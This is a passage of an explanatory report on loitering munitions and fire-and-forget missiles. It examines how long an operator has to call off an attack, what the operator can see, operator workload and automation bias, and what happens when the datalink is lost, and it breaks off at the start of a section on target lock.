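# Loitering munitions, fire-and-forget missiles and the ability to call off an attack

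## What is a loitering munition, and how does it differ from a fire-and-forget missile?

A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead that can wait over an area before diving into a target. Soldiers and journalists also call it a suicide drone or kamikaze drone. The smallest weigh under two kilograms and fit in a rucksack, while the largest weigh more than a hundred kilograms and launch from canisters on a truck. A fire-and-forget missile guides itself to its target after launch, with no further input from the person who fired it. The best-known examples are anti-tank missiles that infantry fire from the shoulder.

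Loitering munitions and fire-and-forget missiles both carry electronics that steer them, and both destroy themselves when they strike. The usual distinction is that operators of many loitering munitions can watch the target through a camera in the aircraft and send an abort, a command that stops the attack before impact. *Loitering Munitions* (2017), an influential early survey by Dan Gettinger and Arthur Holland Michel for the Center for the Study of the Drone, lists this "wave off" feature among the weapons' attractions and states that traditional rockets, mortars and missiles lack it. The distinction is roughly right but doesn't work as a definition, because some loitering munitions need no operator after launch and some missiles have an operator who can steer them in flight.

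### Seekers, datalinks and lock-on

Most of the differences come from two components, the seeker and the datalink. The seeker is the sensor and processor that detect a target and steer the weapon towards it. Infrared seekers detect heat, electro-optical seekers use an ordinary camera picture, and anti-radiation seekers follow the transmissions of an enemy radar. The datalink is the radio, satellite or fibre-optic connection that carries video to the operator and commands to the weapon. A weapon may have a seeker alone or both components. In the simplest camera drones, a human pilot replaces the seeker, finding the target and steering towards it over the datalink.

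Lock-on is the moment when the seeker fixes on one object and begins to home on it. With lock-on before launch, the person firing can see the object, and the seeker has already locked on to it when the missile leaves the tube. With lock-on after launch, the missile first flies towards an area, and the seeker finds the target at the end of the flight. The SLAM-ER, an American cruise missile that aircraft launch at land targets and ships, uses lock-on after launch. According to Defense Update's *SLAM-ER Guided Missile*, it navigates by satellite and inertial guidance until it is several miles from the target, then switches on an infrared sensor and compares the scene with reference images stored on board.

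The difference matters for human judgement because a gunner who locks on before launch has looked at the actual target. If the missile locks on after launch, the choice of target depends on how well the scene matches the stored images, unless a datalink lets someone look at the picture.

### Two weapons from launch to impact

The Javelin is the standard example of a fire-and-forget anti-tank missile. The gunner looks through a reusable sight, the command launch unit, and places a cursor over the chosen vehicle. The unit then passes the lock-on to the missile, as Lockheed Martin, which builds the weapon with Raytheon, describes the sequence. In its usual attack mode the missile climbs, to a peak of about 150 metres according to the reference page *FGM-148 Javelin*, and comes down on the roof of the vehicle, where the armour is thin. An infrared seeker does the steering. The missile needs "no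 external commands"|

 in flight; in Lockheed Martin's exact words, it flies "without external commands, controls or target designation". The gunner can therefore take cover, move or reload at once, and that is the point of the design, because a soldier who has to keep guiding a missile remains exposed to return fire. The price is that all the human judgement comes before the launch. If the vehicle's crew climb out with their hands up while the missile is in the air, the gunner can do nothing about it.

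The Switchblade 300, a small American loitering munition, spreads the same decisions over a longer period. According to the maker's data sheet, AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300 Block 20* (2025), it weighs 1.7 kilograms and one person can deploy it in under two minutes. After leaving its tube, it cruises at about 100 kilometres an hour, less than 153 metres above the ground, and sends live video to a tablet. The operator indicates what the camera should look at, and the onboard computer flies the aircraft there, according to an AeroVironment executive quoted in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023).

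When a target appears, the operator taps it on the screen. The camera can pan from straight ahead to the left, so the aircraft can circle a target, keep it in view and start its attack directly from the orbit. The operator also chooses among three attack angles and sets the point of detonation. After committing to the attack, the operator can still call it off and recommit the munition later.

The Switchblade's differences from the Javelin are limited in two ways. The War Zone's *Drone Warfare's Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* reports that once a person has designated the target, the Switchblade can fly itself the rest of the way, which helps when the radio link drops out close to the ground. In its last moments, it may therefore behave much like a self-guiding missile. It can also wait only a short time. The trade magazine European Security & Defence gives its endurance as a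 little over 20 minutes. Flying to its maximum range of 30 kilometres at cruising speed takes almost 18 of those minutes.

### Waiting, calling off and selecting

Descriptions of these weapons often conflate three questions: whether the weapon waits, whether an operator can call it off, and who or what selects the target. A weapon can wait without an operator watching it, and a person may have chosen the target of a weapon that nobody can recall.

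| Weapon | Does it wait over an area? | Can an operator call it off? | Who or what selects the target? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Javelin | No | No | The gunner, before launch |
| SLAM-ER | No | In effect yes, while a crew controls it by datalink | Planners before launch, or a crew in flight |
| Harpy | Yes, for hours | Not in its fire-and-forget form | The seeker, from radar types loaded beforehand |
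| Harop | Yes, for up to nine hours | Yes | The operator, from live video |
| Switchblade 300 | Yes, for about 20 minutes | Yes | The operator, from live video |

The U.S. Navy's *SLAM-ER Missile* (2021) lists a two-way datalink through which a crew can control the missile, and The War Zone notes that it can also attack autonomously. NAVAIR's *Fleet Sharpens Skills with SLAM-ER* describes a test in which a fighter released the missile from more than 50 nautical miles away and the crew of a second aircraft took control of it. The missile hit a target that had not been part of the briefing. These Navy accounts don't describe an abort command, but a crew that can redirect the missile to a new target can presumably also steer it away from the original one.

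So an operator can call off some missiles that never loiter after launching them, but not the Javelin, even though a person picked its target. The one combination missing from the table is a weapon that finds its own target but that an operator can still stop. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) sells such a weapon, the Mini Harpy, which has both a camera and a radar-homing seeker. IAI offers it with an operator in control or fully autonomous, with "abort and re-attack capability".

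### The Harpy and the Harop

The same company's two larger weapons belong to one family but differ greatly in design. One of them, the Harpy, attacks air-defence radars. Its crew program it on the ground and launch it from a canister, and it then flies to a set area and circles. Its seeker compares radar signals with a library of known air-defence systems, and the aircraft dives when it finds a match. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), written with IAI's help, explains that the Harpy breaks off by itself, without an operator's command, if the radar stops transmitting. Losing the signal is the only change that can make it break off, so it would continue its attack even if a civilian convoy were passing the radar.

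IAI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025) calls the weapon both a loitering munition and "Fire and Forget". Both terms fit because the Harpy can wait in the air for a target, which makes it a loitering munition, and works independently of its operator, which makes it fire-and-forget.

The Harpy can search for a target for much longer than an ordinary fire-and-forget missile. Kelsey Atherton's *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* (Brookings, 2021) compares it with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes before detonating and has a range of some 55 miles, while the Harpy can search for two and a half hours and cover more than 300 miles. A crew firing a HARM only has to consider a fairly small area over a short period, whereas a crew launching a Harpy accepts an attack on any matching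 radar that transmits in a large area while the weapon is searching, without knowing which radar it will hit or what will be next to it.

Armies may not use the Harpy as its brochure describes. Bode and Watts report that IAI developed a datalink for it in the early 2000s so that people could designate targets remotely, and they found it unclear whether any force has fielded such systems in autonomous mode. The table therefore describes the Harpy as advertised, as a fire-and-forget weapon.

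The Harop shares the Harpy's airframe shape, launch canisters and ground control shelter, but IAI replaced the radar-homing seeker with a day and night camera and added a two-way datalink with a range of about 200 kilometres. The Harop still flies to its waiting area by itself. An operator, who may have several in the air, then picks one, searches with its camera, selects a target from the video and orders the attack. If the situation changes before impact, the operator can abort and send the same aircraft against another target within its nine hours of flight. IAI's *HAROP Long Range Loitering Munition* (2025) presents the operator's role as a way of "avoiding collateral damage".

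The brochure also advertises "autonomous platform operation", which appears to mean flying and navigation, since the operator authorises the strike. Target type probably explains much of the difference between the two related weapons. An air-defence radar can be identified by the characteristic frequencies on which it transmits. Tanks, supply depots and command posts, which the Harop can also attack, don't transmit such signals, so a person or a machine has to recognise them in an image.

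### From radar hunters to mass use

Loitering munitions were first developed to counter surface-to-air missiles. According to Atherton, writing for Brookings, the United States lost more than 200 aircraft to these missiles in Vietnam. Air forces responded by sending crews to provoke the missiles' radars into transmitting so that other aircraft could attack them. An expendable aircraft could find and attack the radars without risking a pilot. Developers built the first generation of loitering munitions for this job in the 1980s, and IAI unveiled the Harpy in the early 1990s.

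Extending the idea to other targets proved harder. In the 1990s, the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, jointly developed the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) to hunt mobile missile launchers, using a laser sensor to compare the shapes of vehicles with stored models. The Air Force dropped it in the early 2000s because it judged the lack of human oversight too great a risk, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone. Britain's Fire Shadow, which could loiter for about six hours, had cost an estimated $300 million by 2013, but the technology was still not mature enough.

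The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan drew attention to small weapons that infantry could carry. The US Army required a munition that weighed under 3 kilograms, could fly for at least 15 minutes, could track targets by itself in cluttered surroundings, and let operators call off an attack in flight. In July 2011 the Army ordered the Switchblade for rapid use in Afghanistan, and the Marines followed in 2012, according to the reference page *AeroVironment Switchblade*. Cheaper cameras and computers had made it practical to give an infantry platoon a weapon with a live picture, which far larger systems had struggled to provide.

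Loitering munitions soon came into wider use. Azerbaijan flew Harops over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016, and in the 2020 war it used loitering munitions to break Armenian air defences before attacking tanks. In 2023 Bode and Watts cited research suggesting that manufacturers in up to 24 states were making them. In Ukraine, uncrewed aircraft of all kinds have become the largest single source of casualties, according to *UAVs* (2026), a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London. James Page argues in *Clear Warning*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, that the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, was the first major war between states in which both sides used drones and loitering munitions from the start.

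### Where the category ends

Page's claim depends on what the weapons are called, because most of them were Iranian Shahed-136s. The Shahed is a long-range one-way attack drone, an uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and does not return. In its ordinary form, it flies to fixed coordinates without searching for a target, and no operator selects one through a camera on the way. The War Zone calls such aircraft "truly 'fire and forget' weapons".

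Page nonetheless counts the Shahed as a loitering munition and objects to calling it a drone, arguing that drones are built for recovery and reuse. Shephard Media's *March Drone Digest* (2026) also uses "loitering munition" for this class of weapon. Other sources treat waiting as the defining feature. *Small drones, big problem*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, classes loitering munitions as only one type of one-way attack drone, and the IISS study also treats the two terms separately. The second usage is more helpful for questions about aborting an attack, since it does not apply the word "loitering" to an aircraft that flies straight to a map reference.

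First-person-view (FPV) drones are another borderline case. They are small, often improvised aircraft whose pilots see through an onboard camera and steer them into a target. They are armed and expendable, many could circle before striking, and a pilot with a working link can break off an attack by turning away. But they come from hobby and racing aircraft, they depend on continuous piloting, and analysts who track the war in Ukraine usually list them separately from purpose-built loitering munitions.

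The defence analyst Paul Scharre uses a narrower definition. In his book *Army of None*, as Atherton summarises it, he reserves "loitering munition" for weapons that search for, decide on and attack targets by themselves, with no possibility of human intervention. This includes the Harpy but excludes the Harop and the Switchblade, which their makers sell as loitering munitions. The makers' own terms vary too, since AeroVironment has marketed the Switchblade as a "loitering missile" and IAI refers to its own products as missiles. Loitering munitions are usually expendable, but IAI's small Rotem quadcopter can fly back to its operator if it finds nothing to attack.

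Whether loitering munitions can be called off depends partly on how the term is defined. Under Scharre's definition, none can. Page's definition includes both Harops, which an operator can recall, and huge numbers of Shaheds, which normally nobody can. Bode and Watts, who use a broad definition but looked mainly at purpose-built systems, found that makers advertise most existing models as having a human operator who authorises the strike and can abort it.

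## How much time does an operator have to abort, and what can the operator see?

An operator who aborts an attack is reacting to something on a screen, and by the time the weapon turns, that something is several seconds old. The video takes a moment to arrive. The operator has to notice that the scene has changed, work out what the change is and decide to stop. The command then travels back to the weapon, which needs time to swing away from its aim point. Together these delays fix the end of the abort window, the period after launch in which an operator can still see a new fact, judge it and act on it before impact:

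*time needed = video delay + recognition and decision + command delay + time to turn away*

*closing distance = speed × time needed*

Anything that enters the picture after the weapon has passed the closing distance comes too late, however good the operator is.

### A worked example

The four delays in the table below are assumptions for a direct radio link and an alert operator, not measurements of any particular weapon. The speeds are those of two Israeli weapons. The Rotem L, the light version of IAI's quadcopter munition, has a listed terminal speed of 90 kilometres an hour, or 25 metres a second. The Delilah, a cruise missile that can circle while a weapons officer in an aircraft studies its video, dives at about 290 metres a second.

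| Step | Assumed time | Distance flown at 25 m/s | Distance flown at 290 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video reaches the operator | 0.3 s | 7.5 m | 87 m |
| Operator recognises the change and decides | 2.5 s | 62.5 m | 725 m |
| Command reaches the weapon | 0.3 s | 7.5 m | 87 m |
| Weapon turns away | 2.0 s | 50 m | 580 m |
| Total | 5.1 s | about 130 m | about 1.5 km |

For the Rotem L, 130 metres can be most of the dive, because it flies only 91 to 305 metres above the ground. If it dived straight down at full speed from 305 metres, the dive would last about 12 seconds, and the operator could still react to anything that appeared in the first seven seconds. From 91 metres, the dive would take less than four seconds, so the operator would have to decide whether to attack before it began.

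The decision time is the least certain of the four figures. Two and a half seconds may be enough for an operator who is already worried about a particular doorway, but not for one who wants to ask a commander. If the operator takes ten seconds to decide, the last chance to abort comes 315 metres from the target for the Rotem L and almost 3.7 kilometres from it for the Delilah.

Two seconds may also be too short for the turn. A sideways acceleration of 1 g shifts a weapon by about 20 metres in that time, whatever its forward speed. That might spare someone from the Rotem L's two grenades, but probably not from the Delilah's 30-kilogram warhead. A fast missile in a steep dive would need even longer to avoid hitting the ground.

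Satellite links add more delay. According to CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, data takes about a second to travel from the United States to a drone over Yemen. A second in each direction would raise the total to 6.5 seconds and the Delilah's closing distance to 1.9 kilometres. Major Craig Babbitt, who commanded a squadron of American armed Predator drones, gave a much longer figure in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Division of Labor*. He said a six-second satellite delay was the only reason pilots in the United States did not fly entire missions. Small munitions that communicate directly with a nearby operator avoid this problem, so the example assumes 0.3 seconds.

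In the 5.1 seconds between the last useful picture and impact, someone on foot covers about seven metres, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 70. A road that looks empty to the operator in that picture may therefore not be empty at impact.

### What the last useful picture shows

Suppose the weapon's camera has a 20-degree field of view and produces an image 1,280 pixels wide. At 130 metres, the image covers a strip about 45 metres wide, and a standing person 1.75 metres tall is about 50 pixels high. At 1.5 kilometres, the strip is about 520 metres wide and the same person is 4 pixels high.

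At fifty pixels, the operator can usually tell that a person is there but may not be able to tell what the person is carrying. A metre-long rifle or walking stick would be about 28 pixels long and less than two pixels wide. At four pixels, the operator might not even notice a person, let alone tell a soldier from a farmer. These figures are also optimistic, because they are for a person viewed from the side. In a vertical dive, the camera would show mainly the head and shoulders, about 14 pixels across at the nearer distance. Compression and a weak signal would blur the picture further.

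The video gets clearer as the munition descends, so the operator gets the best view when it is too late to abort. Circling the target first, as the Switchblade can, avoids some of this problem and is a real advantage of loitering. But more time to look doesn't help much if the video isn't detailed enough to show who is there and whether they are armed. CorpWatch quotes the chat transcript of an American drone strike in which analysts watched a group of people for long enough to report that one had put a weapon down to pray, picked it up again and climbed into a truck. About 20 minutes after the missiles were fired, the soldiers realised that they could not have identified women and children in such pixelated video, and that the report of weapons was also wrong.

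### The train at Grdelica

The clearest public case of something entering an operator's view too late predates most loitering munitions. On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia, and both of its bombs hit a passenger train. A committee reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), and its report gives NATO's account and a critic's reply.

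The crew released the first weapon from many miles away and guided it remotely, using a screen about five inches across. The committee described the bombs as laser-guided, but the American deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, described an electro-optically guided bomb. Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) cites a press report that the weapon was an AGM-130, which uses satellite guidance at first and then lets the crew steer it by its video picture. An AGM-130 fits NATO's description better than a laser-guided bomb does. The committee counted at least ten dead and 15 injured; Human Rights Watch (2000) counted 20 dead.

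General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, told reporters the next day that the pilot had been staring at the aim point when a flash of movement appeared "with less than a second to go". Clark said it was then too late to divert the bomb, and he played the video to show how suddenly the train had arrived. In January 2000 a German newspaper revealed that the tape had run too fast. CBS News' *Did NATO Alter Bombing Tape?* reported that it ran at nearly three times normal speed. NATO blamed a software error. Its staff had confirmed the error the previous autumn but had not told the public. The Pentagon maintained that the crew still couldn't have diverted the weapon.

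Ekkehard Wenz, a German who sent the tribunal a technical report, argued that whoever controlled the bomb had far more time than NATO claimed and had aimed at the train on purpose. The ICTY committee rejected the accusation. In the frames it studied, the cross hairs stayed on the bridge throughout, and the train came into view only while the bomb was in flight. The committee reasoned that even on Wenz's estimate, the crew probably had "less than 7 or 8 seconds".

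The disagreement affects whether an abort was possible under the time budget above. If the operator had less than a second, it was not. If Clark took his figure from the fast tape, the real interval was still under three seconds, which is too short on the assumed delays. Seven seconds would have left about two to spare, but only if the operator noticed the train as soon as it appeared. Clark described someone concentrating on a cross in the middle of a small screen, and the committee pointed out that either crew member would probably have been doing several things at once in a fast aircraft over hostile territory. An abort may therefore have been possible for a couple of seconds without anyone noticing. The actual weapon's delays are not public, so this comparison can't settle the case.

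Lack of time does not explain the second bomb. The crew knew they had hit a train, but they circled back and aimed at the other end of the bridge. Clark said the pilot still believed he had to complete the mission. The train had slid forward, smoke and cloud covered the bridge as the bomb approached, and the bomb struck the train again. Amnesty International argued that the crew should have called off the second attack, and that an aircraft could have checked the line for trains before the first. The committee was divided over whether the crew had been reckless but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. A longer abort window would have made little difference, because the crew had already decided to go on.

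### One operator, several weapons

The time budget so far assumes that the operator can give each weapon full attention. A Harop operator may have several aircraft in the air, and if two dive together, one has to wait while the operator judges the other. If each needs 2.5 seconds of judgement, the time needed to abort the second rises from 5.1 to 7.6 seconds. In 7.6 seconds a weapon covers 190 metres at 25 metres a second, or 2.2 kilometres at 290 metres a second, so the abort process must begin at least that far from the target.

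Researchers often use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many aircraft one person can handle. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality control table for drone fleets, explains that fan-out depends on activity time and interaction time. In its simplest form, fan-out is the time an aircraft stays usefully busy (activity time) divided by the time the operator must spend on it (interaction time). If an aircraft can work for 60 seconds after ten seconds of attention, one person can run six aircraft.

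That sum assumes that the aircraft need attention in an orderly sequence. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added the time that aircraft spend waiting for the operator, and the predicted capacity fell by up to 67 per cent. Most of the waiting came from loss of situation awareness, meaning that the operator hadn't yet realised that an aircraft needed attention. This is the worst kind of delay for an abort, because a diving munition can't hold its position while it waits for the operator.

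In an experiment closer to the task of redirecting weapons in flight, 42 U.S. Navy personnel each monitored 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and reassigned them to urgent new targets while doing other work. With 16 missiles, their performance fell significantly on three measures, and so did their awareness of the situation. The researchers suggested that performance suffers badly once an operator is busy about 70 per cent of the time. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they manage 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

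*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), however, answers its title's question with a firm yes. In the team's November 2021 trial at a U.S. Army urban training site, two commanders worked in shifts, each running a swarm of air and ground robots alone through a virtual-reality headset. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload from physical measurements, speech and other signals. It classified only 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates as overload, and the commanders completed their missions.

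This result is impressive, but the commanders mostly gave orders to groups of robots, such as an order to survey a building, and the robots worked out the details. Printed tags stood in for hostile fighters and civilians, and the robots read the tags to identify them. Nobody had to decide from a few blurred pixels whether a person was a civilian while a warhead was on its way. One person can probably direct a hundred robots between decisions of that kind, but this result doesn't show that the same person could make several of them in the same five seconds.

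### Trusting the machine's suggestion

Recognition software may mark an object on the operator's screen as a tank or a soldier before the operator has decided what it is. To abort, the operator must then disagree with the software. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily, leads people to act on bad advice and to miss problems when no alert points them out.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested people's tendency to overtrust AI in a simulated drone campaign. Participants saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.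 The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were random.

In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67 per cent. Accuracy after a disagreement fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. Participants were less willing to switch if they had first identified civilians than if they had first identified enemies.

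Some of this deference was reasonable. Participants rated their confidence at only about 55 out of 100 and never learned whether they had been right, so they had reason to listen to a second opinion. The task also tested memory, while an operator with a working datalink can keep looking at the target. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests with trained people.

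Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, did use military participants. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. An adviser, presented as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave a right or wrong answer, and the cadets could change their own. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

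Members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9 per cent of the trials where they could have checked the answer themselves. The cadets made this error less often. They changed their answers only a little more than half as often as the public did, and were more willing to change them when they heard that the adviser had been tested extensively. It made little difference to them whether the advice came from an AI or a person.

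Training may be the reason, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, against 52 per cent for the public. With two possible answers, 52 per cent is barely better than guessing, so members of the public had more reason to take advice. The 9 per cent is also not directly comparable with the 58 and 67 per cent in the drone experiments, which count only cases in which the robot's answer differed from the participant's.

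People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

### From the simulator to combat

None of these experiments asked people to watch a weapon dive and decide whether to stop it, so their results should be applied to that decision with caution. Laboratory studies may well exaggerate automation bias. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine relied on online workers who earned money by finishing tasks quickly and had no stake in the answers. Three that gave experts a realistic version of their own work found much weaker evidence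 of bias, and the four that found none all had experts doing tasks from their own field. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical decisions in the military, no participant mentioned following the robot blindly, and several wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. But people may defer to a machine without noticing, so these written comments are weak evidence.

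Stress could have the opposite effect. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) argues that automation bias grows under the high pressure typical of war, and warns that adding a human at the end of the process may provide only the appearance of control. An experiment with pathologists, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), partly supports the claim about pressure. Time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

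Results on workload are probably optimistic. Adams and colleagues assumed that the commander would have reliable links with little delay and would sit in a command centre away from the fighting. An operator in a trench may have a slow or unreliable link, and may lose the picture altogether. The safest conclusion from the simulators is that more weapons per person and longer delays make a timely abort less likely. The exact number of weapons at which an operator fails and the share of bad suggestions that a trained operator would accept in combat remain unknown.

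### Better cameras and software alerts

Cameras that show more and software that warns the operator when a civilian appears would help, but neither would remove the limit.

A sharper camera lets the operator recognise at 1.5 kilometres what is now visible only at 130 metres, which could save a person already standing near the target. To put 50 pixels on a person at 1.5 kilometres, a camera with the same 20-degree view would need an image almost 15,000 pixels wide. Sharper video also needs a faster connection. CorpWatch reports that one of Raytheon's drone cameras needed 1 to 3 megabits a second, while its higher-resolution successor needed 3 to 10. If the video overloads the datalink, the picture arrives later, and the operator loses some of the time the better camera was meant to add.

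Zooming in avoids the huge image but narrows the view to less than two degrees, or a strip about 45 metres wide at 1.5 kilometres. The operator's last chance to abort comes 5.1 seconds before impact. At that point, a train travelling at 90 kilometres an hour that will reach the aim point at the moment of impact is still almost 130 metres away, well outside the picture. The wide view would include the train but show people as specks. A second camera or another drone overhead could cover both, but would add another screen to watch.

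Alerts could shorten the largest delay, which is the time the operator takes to recognise a problem and decide whether to abort. If a warning cut that time from 2.5 seconds to 1, the total delay would fall to 3.6 seconds, and the last chance to abort would come 90 metres from the target for the Rotem L and about a kilometre away for the Delilah. That is a worthwhile gain if the warning is right. But an operator who relies on alerts may stop searching the picture, and then nobody would see a civilian whom the software missed. Operators would also learn to ignore the alerts if there were false alarms.

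Even with alerts, operators can't supervise as many weapons as one might hope. Cummings and Mitchell also modelled a highly automated system in which the operator stepped in only for exceptions, and waiting caused by poor situation awareness still cut capacity by 36 per cent. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), online participants watched drones whose software explained its own actions. Their median workload scores were 66 and 72.5 in the simpler scenarios. The scores rose to 86 and 84.5 when several events happened at once and at least one drone responded wrongly, which is when an operator would most need to think clearly about an abort.

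Designers can also change what happens when the operator is slow. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes a simulation in which software needs a supervisor's approval to release a mission, and the evidence of a threat expires. The software released the mission in every run when the supervisor took up to ten seconds, but in none when the supervisor took 20 seconds, because the evidence had expired after about 18.5 seconds. The paper recommends considering human decision times as well as sensor speed when setting the expiry time. In this design, a long delay by the operator prevents the action, whereas with an abort function, the strike goes ahead if the operator is still in doubt when the window closes.

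## What happens when the link to the operator is lost?

An operator can abort an attack only while the datalink works. If the video freezes or a command fails to arrive, the weapon carries out the lost-link behaviour that its designers or crew programmed before launch. Some weapons break off the attack, others continue to the object the operator marked, and a few can search for a target on their own. Two munitions with the same abort button can therefore behave quite differently once jamming starts.

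### Why links fail close to the target

Most small munitions communicate by radio, and a radio link that carries live video needs a fairly clear path between the two antennas. Hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth block it. The War Zone puts the usual control distance at about a dozen miles, and often far less, unless another aircraft, a tower or a balloon relays the signal.

Over flat ground, the greatest distance at which two antennas have a clear path is roughly

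*distance in kilometres = 3.57 × (√h₁ + √h₂)*

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antennas in metres. If the operator's antenna stands 2 metres high and the munition flies at 100 metres, the path is clear out to about 41 kilometres. At a height of 10 metres, it is clear only to about 16. So if the target is 30 kilometres away, the link fails once the munition drops below about 49 metres. Radio waves bend slightly around the Earth, which adds some 15 per cent to these distances, but trees and houses often take away more than that.

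How much this matters depends on the angle of the dive. A munition diving vertically at 25 metres a second covers the last 49 metres in two seconds, when it would be too late to abort even with a working link. In a 10-degree dive from the same height, it flies another 280 metres after the link fails, which takes 11 seconds. With the assumed delay of 5.1 seconds between picture and turn, the operator could have aborted during the first six of those seconds if the link had held.

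Jamming also gets worse as the munition nears its target. A jammer transmits on the frequencies the link uses, so that the receiver can't pick out the operator's signal. It works best when it is near the munition and the operator is far away, and crews in Ukraine have fitted small jammers to the vehicles that drones attack.

Satellite links work beyond the horizon, but a steep dive can tilt the antenna away from the sky. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons learned for Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, described this problem to Business Insider. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reports him saying that steep dives and aggressive manoeuvres sometimes break the link of the Hornet, an American-designed strike drone that communicates through SpaceX's Starlink satellites. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, which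 summarises the same interview, adds that operators often lose the signal shortly before impact.

The link may also fail at high speed. On 19 October 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Starlink equipment was failing on parts of the front at 130 to 161 kilometres an hour, which restricted midrange strike drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Fast-Moving Drones Face Starlink Shutdowns at 130–161 km/h, Zelenskyy Warns*. Euromaidan Press gives the Hornet a cruising speed of 100 to 120 kilometres an hour and a dive speed of 200 to 300. If the shutdown affects a Hornet's terminal, the link would work during the search and fail soon after the dive began.

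When an abort command travels over a commercial network, the company that owns the network can also cut the link. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that SpaceX blocked Starlink for Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February 2026, after Russian developers had begun fitting terminals to drones on a large scale.

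Most of these causes occur together in the last part of the flight, when the munition is low, fast, nose-down and close to the enemy's jammers. That is also when an operator is most likely to notice that the target is not what it seemed, for example that a supposed military truck is an ambulance.

### Breaking off, continuing or searching

The lost-link behaviours differ in their military drawbacks and in how much of the operator's judgement they preserve. In the table, a target profile is the set of sensor characteristics that a weapon treats as a target, such as the shape of a tank.

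| Behaviour | Military cost | Danger to civilians | What remains of the operator's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break off | The attack fails and the army may lose the weapon; the enemy can save a target by cutting the link | Low near the target, but the warhead has to come down somewhere | All of it, since no strike goes ahead without a working link |
| Continue to the marked object | Low, though the weapon may hit something no longer worth hitting | Affects anyone who arrives after the link fails, or whom the operator misidentified | The choice of object, as it looked when the operator marked it |
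| Search alone | Low if the software works; mistakes waste weapons and may hit friendly troops | Highest, because nobody checks the object or its surroundings | The area, target profile and time limit set before launch |

A weapon that loses its link can break off in several ways. The War Zone describes drones that enter a planned holding pattern, where the operator may regain contact, and others that fly back to a chosen point. According to UNIAN, the Blaze, an interceptor from the Latvian company Origin Robotics, uses radar and computer vision to home in on enemy drones, but a person confirms each engagement and the aircraft self-destructs if its link breaks. An interceptor self-destructs in the air, often well above anyone's head, but a munition low over a town has no harmless option because it must explode, crash or carry its warhead somewhere else.

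Breaking off also takes time. Radio links often drop out briefly, so designers have to choose how long the weapon waits before it treats the link as lost. Suppose it waits one second and then needs two more to turn away. In those three seconds it covers 75 metres at 25 metres a second, or 250 metres at the Hornet's top dive speed of 300 kilometres an hour. If the link fails any closer to the target than that, even a weapon built to break off will probably strike. A shorter wait would reduce that distance, but brief dropouts would then make the weapon abandon attacks the operator still wanted.

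A weapon needs a way to navigate if it is to fly home, and jamming often disrupts satellite navigation along with the datalink. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes drones from the Estonian company Krattworks that compare the view from a downward camera with stored satellite images. The same software can guide a drone home or onward through the jammed area until it regains satellite navigation.

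### Target lock on the Hornet and other drones

Target lock keeps a drone homing on an object the operator has marked, even if jamming or another failure cuts the video or the command channel. Once the operator marks the target in the video, software stores its appearance, follows it from frame to frame and corrects the drone's course.

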